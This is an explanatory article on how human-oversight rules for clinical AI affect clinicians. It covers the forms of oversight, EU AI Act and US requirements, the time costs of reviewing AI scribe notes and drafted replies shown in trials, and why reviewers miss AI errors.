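# Unintended effects of human-oversight requirements on clinical AI use

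## What oversight rules ask of clinicians

A human-oversight requirement is a rule that a person must check or approve an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output, or must be able to override it. The rule may come from a statute, a regulation, a product's labelling or a hospital's own policy. In medicine the person is nearly always a clinician, and the purpose is to stop a wrong output from harming a patient. Checking also has unintended effects. It takes time, adds warnings to screens already full of them, can delay urgent treatment, and changes who is blamed for an error and how far clinicians trust the tools. The size of these effects depends first on what a rule requires. The usual phrase, "human in the loop", covers anything from an optional override that a doctor may never use to a requirement that a second person approve before she can proceed.

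### The tools

Clinical AI comes in several kinds, and each gives the reviewer something different to check.

A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to get worse. The software recalculates it from the electronic record and raises an alert when it passes a threshold. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common target. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes the scores used in emergency departments as often locally developed and unregulated. A clinician can verify little about an alert from the score alone, so she has to go and assess the patient.

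Image-reading tools mark suspicious areas on a scan or grade the whole image. Their output is in principle the easiest to check, because the radiologist can look at the same image. Breast screening is the best-tested case. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews how AI affects clinicians' diagnostic performance and prominently features MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard two readers.

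Generative AI drafts text for a clinician to file or send. Some tools draft replies to patients' messages, and ambient scribes listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. To review the note, the clinician has to compare fluent text with her own memory of the conversation.

AI agents go further than decision support by taking actions themselves. An agent might look up a test result, renew a drug and book the follow-up, each step building on the last. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, cites a pilot programme in Utah in which autonomous AI handles prescription renewals. Ordinary decision support leaves the clinician to decide whether to act on a recommendation, but an agent may already have acted. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* points out that clinicians may therefore need to know the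 system's current state, what it has done, what it will do next and under what conditions it stops or hands over to a person.

### From a right to ignore to a hard stop

The forms of oversight below are listed roughly by how much they interrupt clinicians, from least to most, though signing off a long note properly can take longer than typing a one-line reason.

| Form | What the clinician has to do | Example |
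|---|---|---|
| Ability to override | Nothing, unless she disagrees | A radiologist disregards a mark that software placed on a scan |
| Acknowledgement | Close or confirm a notice before going on | A nurse clicks away a sepsis alert |
| Sign-off | Read the output, then approve, edit or reject it | A doctor signs a note that an ambient scribe drafted |
| Written reason | Explain a departure from the recommendation | A prescriber types why she is ordering a drug despite a warning |
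| Second reader | Wait for a colleague to judge the same case | Two radiologists read one mammogram |
| Hard stop | Give up the action or get someone else's approval | The system holds an order until a pharmacist releases it |

An override is a clinician's decision to reject or depart from an alert or AI recommendation. Acknowledgements and written reasons are usually soft stops, which are interruptions the user can dismiss without anyone else's approval. A hard stop prevents the action altogether or allows it only with a third party's approval. In its strict sense, "clinician in the loop" means that the AI output affects care only after a clinician has reviewed it. Sign-off meets that definition. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes an example, PI-RADSAI, a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer from MRI scans. It presents its assessment to a radiologist, who confirms, modifies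 or rejects it. The ability to override is not enough to meet the definition, because an output can take effect without anyone having looked at it.

More human checks do not automatically make care safer, and the MASAI breast-screening trial is the clearest evidence. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 under standard double reading, while the reading workload fell by about 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would have been more frequent if radiologists had become less vigilant, were not (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Because radiologists stayed involved throughout, it supports using fewer human readings but provides little evidence about removing them entirely.

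### European law, and when it starts

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets a detailed oversight duty for systems it classes as high-risk. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) expect most clinical AI to fall into that class, including diagnostic imaging, decision support and patient triage.

Article 14 of the Act binds the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must be able to decide against using the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also enable overseers to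 "remain aware" of automation bias, which here means accepting an automated output with too little scrutiny, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

Article 14 of the Act requires less of clinicians than many summaries imply. It requires that a person be able to step in, "as appropriate and proportionate", but not that anyone check every output. The provider may build some oversight measures into the product and leave others to the hospital. The article's only compulsory double check, confirmation by two competent people, applies to remote biometric identification, not to reading scans. The wording on automation bias is limited to awareness, and a clinician can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it. The article also sets no minimum for how many wrong outputs overseers must catch.

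Hospitals have their own duty as deployers, meaning organisations that use a system. Article 26(2) requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Breaches of the duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Neither duty applies yet. Dennstädt and colleagues, writing before the law changed, told hospitals to be ready by August 2026, and cited an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed these duties, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were running late. The official text now gives two dates:

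- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by use (emergency patient triage is one);
- 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk because they are, or are safety components of, products under existing EU product law. Most AI-enabled medical devices belong here.

Even then, the duties will not apply to a type and model already on the market before the date set for it, unless its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using a tool it bought in 2027 for years without Article 14 applying to it.

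The rules for medical devices may change again. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already protects patients equally well, and it may limit several of the Act's requirements there, including Article 14 but not Article 26. MedTech Europe, the industry's association, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements entirely into sector law, but the member states succeeded in keeping both regimes. A separate proposal to revise the device regulations would reopen the matter. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the proposal would move devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply unless the Commission adds them by a further act. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU. The August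 2028 date is current law, but a hospital would be unwise to treat it as settled.

Providers and deployers already have a related duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the July amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

### American law

Federal law in the United States addresses clinical review indirectly, by exempting some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can review its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed this software from the legal definition of a medical device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out four criteria, all of which the software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must display or analyse medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions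 about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The fourth criterion, which concerns oversight, is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software outside this exemption as a device.

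*Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), a final guidance document, gives the agency's current reading of these criteria. FDA issued it on 29 January to replace a version published three weeks earlier. Under one change, the law firm Hooper Lundy reports, FDA will not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single clinically appropriate recommendation. This affects how clinicians review, because a clinician shown one option can only accept or override it, with no others on the screen to compare.

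None of this obliges a clinician to review anything. The criterion applies to the product, and the maker has to satisfy it. FDA also does not require a human reader for devices in general. Sánchez describes an autonomous system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, which met its FDA endpoints in a trial of 900 people with no specialist re-reading the images at the point of care. Its sensitivity was 87.2% (the share of diseased patients it caught) and its specificity was 90.7% (the share of healthy ones it cleared). According to BMJ Future Health, FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. That may be a fair account of their advice, but it would overstate what FDA's statute or Article 14 requires.

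Some states put the duty of oversight directly on the clinician. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review all records created with it, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards, and disclose its use to patients. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that determination. The review workload in Texas therefore grows with every record the software helps to write, while California's law reserves one kind of decision for a professional.

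The more intrusive forms of oversight, such as requiring a typed reason for an override or a hard stop on an order, mostly come from hospitals. Neither Article 14, nor the federal statute, nor these two state laws requires these steps. Hospitals add them when they configure their record systems and can usually remove them. Hospital policy also has to fill in what legislation leaves vague. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* lists what an institution should settle: who reviews, when, with what information, with what power to reverse the decision, and how the review is recorded. Without those details, the paper warns, a nominal checkpoint may meet procedural requirements while leaving the algorithm's influence on care largely unchanged.

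### Why require a person at all

These rules exist for good reason, because AI systems can fail in ways their developers do not see. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises the work of W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan. Price describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that performed well at the hospital where it was built but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. He also notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020, so a hospital often cannot tell whether a tool suits its patients. Sánchez reports that a sepsis model already in clinical use scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance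 and 1 is perfect.

A clinician at the bedside has information that the software lacks. She can see that the patient looks well, or knows that an odd laboratory value came from a spoiled sample. This information helps her in what Price calls the corrective role, which consists of catching errors, adjusting for the situation and spotting bias. Sánchez observes that a clinician can recognise an output that plainly contradicts the patient in front of her, but that in the sepsis case routine use did not reveal the model's poor calibration across patients as a group. Case-by-case review is therefore a reasonable defence against obvious errors but a poor one against miscalibration, which someone can detect only by analysing many cases together.

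Patients also want oversight. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international World Endoscopy Organization survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary, while endoscopists worried about liability, procedural burden and dependence on AI. A named professional also gives patients someone to hold to account, although legal liability for an output the professional has approved is a separate and harder question.

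### What a reviewer needs

A rule can put a clinician in front of an output without giving her any means of judging it. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen (2026) take up this problem in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a commentary from a collaboration between Duke Health in North Carolina and Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. They argue that a clinician's involvement does not amount to oversight on its own. Duke Health's *Comment* gives their four conditions in plain terms, and Yu gives what appear to be the original labels:

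- knowledge of the system ("epistemic capacity");
- time to assess its outputs ("cognitive space");
- authority to challenge its recommendations ("decisional authority");
- the practical ability to intervene ("intervention effectiveness").

Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. A nurse who knows that a sepsis score gives false alarms after surgery, and has time to check, still cannot protect the patient if only a doctor may cancel the treatment that the alert triggered. A doctor with full authority may have no chance to review a prescription before an AI agent sends it to the pharmacy.

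*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* uses the discharge of newborns from hospital to show how the conditions may not occur together in practice. Staff knowledge about a baby's readiness to go home is spread across bedside observation, what the family has learned, coordination between professions and the written record. When AI drafts the document, one professional is still responsible for the final text but may have seen only part of what it describes. Other staff may notice a problem, record it and escalate it without gaining any control over the decision. The paper calls this mismatch oversight asymmetry, meaning that the duty to verify exceeds the knowledge, time or institutional power of the person who carries it.

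Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to build the four conditions into every stage of a system's life, from procurement to retirement, rather than rely on individual vigilance. Price argues that most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to evaluate medical AI. He expects their knowledge to improve as medical schools add lessons on AI, but thinks automation bias will still cloud their judgement under pressure. For now, he would give them clear and limited roles, with training and support. In the longer run, he wants regulators to test how AI systems perform with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples of their output once they are in use. The disagreement is partly about money, because Price's case gets stronger as the cost of meeting the four conditions on an ordinary ward rises.

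The law covers the conditions unevenly. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers knowledge, the power to disregard an output and the means to stop the system, and Article 26 adds competence, training and authority. The US federal criterion on independent review concerns knowledge. None of these provisions explicitly mentions time. The closest is the requirement that European hospitals will have to give overseers "necessary support", but the Act does not say whether this includes time set aside during the working day.

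## The time that review takes

Checking an AI output takes time even when the clinician changes nothing. She has to open it, read it, compare it with the chart or what the patient told her, correct any mistakes and sign it. A tool saves time only if it removes more work than these steps add, and tools differ a good deal in how much they remove.

| Step | Note from an ambient scribe | Drafted reply to a patient | Marks on a scan |
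|---|---|---|---|
| Work the tool removes | Writing the first version | Composing the reply | Usually none, because the radiologist still reads the whole scan |
| Open | Find the draft, sometimes in a separate app | Open the draft along with the patient's message | Display the marks |
| Read | The whole note | The draft as well as the message | Each mark |
| Compare | With her memory of the consultation | With the chart | With the image underneath |
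| Correct | Add, delete or rewrite | Edit the draft or start again | Dismiss false marks |
| Sign | As before | As before | As before |

An AI scribe saves the clinician a lot of typing but gives her a draft to check. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, describe this as a shift from writing notes to evaluating, correcting and sometimes reconstructing them. They point out that she often cannot check the note during the consultation, because the draft does not exist yet and the tool is meant to let her attend to the patient. She checks it afterwards from memory, perhaps after several similar consultations, so comparing the note with what was said is the hardest step. She may notice an invented symptom as she reads, but she will notice a missing one only if she remembers the patient mentioning it.

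### When a saving becomes a loss

A simple formula sets the two sides against each other:

**Net time saved = time saved in producing the work − review time − (share needing correction × correction time)**

In an example with invented numbers, a tool saves a doctor 60 seconds of writing per note. She spends 25 seconds reviewing each draft, and a fifth of the drafts need 60 seconds of correction, an average of 12 seconds per note. She saves 60 − 25 − 12 = 23 seconds per note. If review takes 50 seconds instead, she loses 2 seconds per note. The tool saves her time only if review takes less than 48 seconds.

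The gain is sensitive to review time because it is a small difference between larger numbers. Doubling the review time in the example eliminates the gain, even though the tool drafts as well as before. A vendor's figure for how quickly the software produces a note covers only the first term of the formula.

Review time also depends partly on how carefully the clinician chooses to check. A clinician who signs off on the tool's output without reading it spends almost no time on review, which makes the tool look very efficient. A measured time saving is therefore not evidence that reviewers catch errors, and part of the saving may come from skipped checks.

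### What the scribe trials found

The best measurements from ordinary practice concern ambient scribes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Microsoft's DAX, Nabla or their usual way of working. The trial covered about 72,000 patient encounters (Medical Economics, 2026). *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026), reports that documentation time fell by 9.5% with Nabla and did not change significantly with DAX. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* notes that the trial was limited to a single academic centre and a fairly short period.

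Larger non-randomised studies also find small savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* compares more than 1,800 clinicians who used scribes with 6,770 at the same institutions who did not (EHR stands for electronic health record). Primary care physicians were among those who saved the most time. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, describes a study of five American academic health systems, possibly the same study, in which weekly visits also rose slightly. Clinicians may have spent some of the saved time seeing more patients.

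The time saved per appointment varies more. In a test of Abridge's scribe among 100 clinicians at Sutter Health in California, average documentation time fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment. Gong and colleagues note that Sutter has invested in Abridge. At a children's hospital in Akron, Ohio, 84 clinicians saved 2.8 minutes per appointment, or about an hour and a half a week. The Akron researchers accounted for the trend before clinicians started using the scribe, which makes their result more credible than a plain before-and-after comparison.

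A large total time saving can be small for each physician. Ekstrom reports that Kaiser Permanente's AI scribe, deployed to more than 7,000 physicians, saved nearly 16,000 hours of documentation over ten weeks. That is an average of less than 15 minutes per physician per week.

Pooling the studies has not settled the size of the effect. Ekstrom cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies which found that AI tools reduced documentation workload by 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.93), a moderate effect, but the results varied widely and the studies were generally of low quality. Gong and colleagues pooled only two studies of documentation time and found a reduction of 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval running from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61. Most of that width comes from the cautious method they chose for combining so few studies. The conventional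 method gives an interval that excludes zero, with a reduction of between 0.11 and 0.37. A small average saving is the most plausible reading.

### Why some studies find savings and others do not

Much of the disagreement depends on what researchers time. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, found that documentation took up 36.3% of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2% with one. Yet the whole encounter, including the time clinicians spent reviewing and editing the note, was not significantly shorter. Total encounter time matters more to a clinic trying to work out how many patients it can see.

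Some studies may leave out correction. The meta-analysis *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* records whether anyone edited the AI's output in each study. The entry is "not or unclear" for two simulated studies, one with 60 intensive-care professionals and one using GPT-4 to write discharge summaries for six fictional patients. If nobody edited the text, the measured saving doesn't account for correction time, and perhaps not for review time either. Simulations also produce some of the largest time savings. In one that Gong and colleagues describe, seven junior doctors needed 27 seconds for a progress note with a scribe and 128 seconds without. The reviewers rated the study's risk of bias as critical.

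Clinicians tend to estimate larger time savings than computer logs show. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in one medical group, the record system logged an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day in writing notes, while most participants reported saving hours each week on record work outside clinic hours. The two measures cover different kinds of work and different people, since the survey included all 79 participants and the log analysis included only the 45 high users. The logged saving was small even though it came from the people most likely to benefit.

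Logs can also miss review time. Some AI scribes run in a separate app, and the clinician transfers the text into the record by hand. If she reads and corrects the draft in that app, the record system may count only the time spent on the transfer.

Many of the encouraging studies compare volunteers before and after they start using a scribe, with no control group. Volunteers may be the people with the most to gain, and their workload may change for other reasons. Results can also vary widely between clinicians. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* (Duggan et al., 2025) quotes one clinician who saved 15 minutes a day and another who found the tool "Far less time-saving than I had anticipated." A third valued it for taking notes but said it could not produce a final note fit for closing the visit and billing, so she had to spend time correcting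 every note.

### Burnout falls more than the minutes suggest

Scribes seem to relieve clinicians more than the time savings alone would predict. In the UCLA trial, physicians using either tool rated their workload as lower, even though DAX had not significantly reduced documentation time. Work exhaustion fell by 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Gong and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Afshar and colleagues, in which 66 primary care clinicians started using Abridge at staggered times over 24 weeks. A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement from other people fell by 0.44 points. In a smaller crossover trial, 40 clinicians rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar strains. They rated it at 221 without a scribe and 118 with one.

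Before-and-after studies report larger changes in burnout itself. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025) reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days among 263 clinicians in six American health systems. Among 265 clinicians at Mass General Brigham who answered surveys before and 42 days after they started using a scribe, it fell from 50.6% to 29.4%. The medical-group pilot that logged 13.6 minutes a day found no significant change in burnout.

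Gong and colleagues combined three of the before-and-after studies and found that the odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). Their prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from 0.06 to 3.82, or from a 94% fall in the odds of burnout to a near quadrupling. Because the estimate is based on only three studies, none of them randomised, a hospital cannot assume that its own staff will benefit.

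Rebecca Mishuris, chief health information officer at Mass General Brigham, has said that the modest time savings "are unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout". One reason may be that correcting a draft is less tiring than writing from scratch. Olson and colleagues also found that clinicians could give patients more attention and spent less time documenting after hours. Clinicians' expectations probably explain some of the change, because everyone in these studies knew whether they had a scribe, and most follow-up was short.

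Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues the opposite, citing research in which clinicians spent less time on each note but reported more mental fatigue from interacting with the system and monitoring it. Her article is a perspective covering both decision support and documentation tools. For scribes alone, the randomised trials are better evidence, and they show less exhaustion. Her concern applies better to tools that add a recommendation without reducing the clinician's writing.

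### Replies and scans

A clinician may spend time reading an AI-drafted reply to a patient's message and then not use it. The main study in Gong and colleagues' review is from 2024 and followed 162 physicians for five weeks while GPT-4 drafted replies for them. Their task-load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3 and their exhaustion also fell, but the study had no control group. The review reports an adoption rate of 20% but gives no result for time.

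Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a physician uses one draft in five. Reading any draft takes 10 seconds, and each draft she uses needs no correction and saves 60 seconds of writing. Across five messages she spends 50 seconds reading and saves 60, a gain of 2 seconds per message. If drafts took 15 seconds to read, she would lose time overall, even though each draft she used saved time. Measuring only the drafts that physicians use would miss the time they spend reading the others.

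Image-reading tools can add work more directly. In a 2024 study of 91 cases at a German academic centre, radiologists used software that marks suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans. Average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, but their workload ratings did not change significantly. One passage of the review links the longer reading to complex cases. The software did not replace any part of the reading, so the radiologists had to consider each mark on top of their usual work. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, by contrast, AI support saved work because it replaced many of the second human readings.

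Newer radiology studies do little to settle the question. Two from 2025 looked at trainees, but the review gives no reading time for either. One, in the United States, reported lower workload without publishing the values. In the other, 12 radiology residents in Zambia used a tool for diagnosing pneumonia on chest X-rays and rated the workload at a low 1.86 on a seven-point scale, but the study had no control group.

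Workload ratings were also lower when a decision-support tool replaced existing work and higher when it added to it. In a simulation of massive blood transfusion, 44 clinicians rated their workload at 57.1 with a decision-support tool and 64.5 when they worked from paper. In a children's emergency department, software that predicts sepsis added alerts to the existing work, and the workload rating rose from 43 to 57.

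### Reviewing a whole consultation

Review can also replace much more work than writing a note. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this with AMIE, a Google research system that questions patients by text chat. They modified it to gather the patient's history but give no diagnosis or treatment advice until a physician had approved it. The physician reviewed asynchronously, after the chat had ended. This avoids a bottleneck in live supervision, such as that of Mo, a medical chatbot run by the French company Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes.

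Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Each actor went through the same case three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians had to follow the same rule as AMIE about withholding advice. After each chat, AMIE or the clinician wrote a structured note and a draft message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.

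Twenty more experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who had produced them. Their screen showed the full transcript, the note and the message side by side. The note set out the patient's account, any measurements, an assessment and a plan. The physicians could edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

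Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing those of the human clinicians, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes. It was substantially faster than a whole consultation by text, but still took about 60% as long as physicians in an earlier study had needed for one. This comparison is across two separate studies, and the time difference could be smaller for a spoken visit because typing slows a consultation.

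Physicians reviewed the control groups' cases a little faster than AMIE's, but a nurse practitioner or another doctor had already spent time on the chat and the note, whereas AMIE's intake used no clinician time.

The physicians accepted the message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases for AMIE, 93.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% for the early-career physicians. Independent physicians rated the overall quality after review favourably in 68.3% of cases for AMIE, 43.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 35% for the early-career physicians. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating these results as a test of ability, since the human clinicians had no training in this unfamiliar way of working. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

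Correction was a large part of the work. Across all groups, reviewers thought about 40% of sections needed a clinically significant edit. Edits lowered the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 21.7% of cases and improved it in very few.

The researchers later interviewed seven of the reviewing physicians and asked them to rate the mental load of each task. The physicians liked the note's familiar layout and preferred overseeing AMIE, but they found editing mentally demanding. They often felt that they had to make one document suit the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. Some of AMIE's histories were a single long paragraph, and the physicians wanted bullet points instead. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that AMIE's longer notes added to the load. Retrospective interviews with seven people cannot establish that, and the study did not measure load closely enough to compare the three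 groups.

### Several tools, and who does the extra work

Hospitals usually evaluate tools one at a time, but clinicians use them together. In another example with invented numbers, a doctor sees 20 patients and answers 30 messages in a day. Her AI scribe saves 23 seconds per note, or 460 seconds in all, and drafted replies save 2 seconds per message, or 60 in all. A risk score asks her to check the data and record whether she agrees, which takes 20 seconds per patient and adds 400 seconds. Checking a tool that suggests billing codes takes 10 seconds per patient and adds 200. Together, the four tools make her day 80 seconds longer, even though two of them save time and the other two take at most 20 seconds each per patient.

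Review probably takes longer than this sum, which leaves out switching between tools. Modi describes software from different vendors running in the same record system without coordination, so that clinicians face overlapping alerts, conflicting recommendations and duplicate requests for documentation. She also argues that hospitals tend to add these tasks without taking any away. Clinicians may have to acknowledge a risk score and record their response even when their assessment of the patient was already clear. Her argument is about how hospitals organise work, and she does not measure the combined time.

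Some of the extra work falls on people who never see the AI tool. Preston and colleagues give the example of an AI scribe that turns a tentative discussion into a definite plan. If the doctor misses the change, a secretary or another clinician who was not in the room may later find that the note does not match the orders and have to work out what the doctor meant. The doctor's logged time still shows a saving. Preston and colleagues base this on how notes travel through a hospital and do not count how often it happens.

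Researchers can measure at least part of the work of review. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) studied AI suggestions for the conclusions of discharge letters in an eye hospital in Freiburg, Germany (*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*). They measured how fast clinicians wrote and how many revisions each letter needed after the supervising senior physician had checked it. A clinic that records only writing speed could report a time saving when it has merely moved the work to a more senior, more expensive member of staff.

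## Why reviewers miss errors

A required review can turn into routine approval without anyone deciding to stop checking. Suppose a doctor signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day, five days a week, and one draft in 1,000 contains an error that could seriously harm a patient. She meets such an error about once every ten weeks, and in between she reads hundreds of drafts with nothing important wrong in them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the likely result automation complacency, in which people watch a highly reliable system less closely over time and so miss the few errors it makes.

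Errors are hard to spot from the text alone, because wrong statements often read as well as right ones. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study using simulated primary care records, one AI summary mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". But the dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control was worsening. The clinician rating the summary found the mistake by checking the full record. A doctor with 19 other documents to sign may not do that, and AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation particularly when they are busy or short of time.

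Skipping a check also rarely has a visible consequence. Most outputs are right, so a doctor who skims and signs is usually right too. If she misses an error, it may surface months later in another department, and she may never hear of it. She therefore comes to believe from experience that skimming is safe.

Some tools make errors often, though. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a companion audit, *One note in three* (2026), which tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 notes the scribes produced, 31.3% had at least one verified failure. *Beyond human ears* cites much lower rates of invented content, around 1–3%, but points out that some studies count only false statements while others include omissions. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use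 scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. A doctor may therefore correct small errors all day but see dangerous ones too rarely to expect them.

### Wrong statements and missing ones

A reviewer can fail by accepting something wrong or by not noticing that something is missing. Two of the three scribes in the audit recorded a physical examination for consultations held by telephone. A doctor can spot that error by reading the note, but she will notice a missing allergy only if she remembers it.

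Fox and colleagues cite three published audits of scribe notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. Not every omission is a fault, because a good note is shorter than the conversation. Fox and colleagues also checked 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public research collections, and every one differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered.

A second AI model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer of clinical notes. Fox and colleagues gave AI checkers pairs of notes, one sound and one flawed, and recorded how often they scored the flawed note lower. They did so at a rate of 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where guessing would give 0.5. It worked better to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the more sensitive version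 of this method still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones.

It is less clear whether people share this weakness. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, describes omissions as particularly hard to spot. But physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors in an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), cited by Fox and colleagues.

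### How many errors get through

A simple formula connects a tool's accuracy to the protection that review gives:

**Errors reaching patients = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Without review, all 30 errors would reach patients. A detection rate of 60% would reduce that number to 12, and a rate of 30% would reduce it to 21.

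A more accurate tool can leave patients worse off if reviewers become less vigilant. Suppose an update cuts the tool's errors from 30 to 20, but doctors, who now see fewer errors, catch 30% of them instead of 60%. They would then miss 14 errors instead of 12. Patients would benefit only if doctors still caught more than 40%.

The formula gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong dose, so a hospital should run the calculation separately for serious errors. It also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce, although in the AMIE study physicians' edits made about a fifth of the diagnoses worse.

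Even a reviewer who never tires can miss errors, because some cases are hard for both her and the software. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give an illustrative example of 1,000 cases. The model gets 75 wrong, and clinicians working alone get 95 wrong, including 15 that the model also gets wrong. A clinician who judged every case exactly as she would alone could catch 60 of the model's 75 errors, or 80%. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, she could expect to catch about 68. Amoei and colleagues cite evidence from breast screening that lesions that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI.

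### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers have to know which outputs are wrong to measure detection, so they often insert errors themselves. Biro and colleagues did this with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Fox and colleagues report that physicians in that study caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. At that rate, 20 to 23 of the 30 errors in the example above would reach patients.

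*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of AI diagnostic advice that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers had inserted serious errors into one group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

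Physicians given only sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases and the second in 76.1%. These averages appear to cover all six cases. Both groups received sound advice on three of them, so the gap on the other three was probably larger. All the physicians had received training, so the trial does not show whether training helps. No group worked without AI, so the trial shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice.

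*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made the right decision far more likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy below the participants' baseline. The effect may have little to do with the advice coming from AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert.

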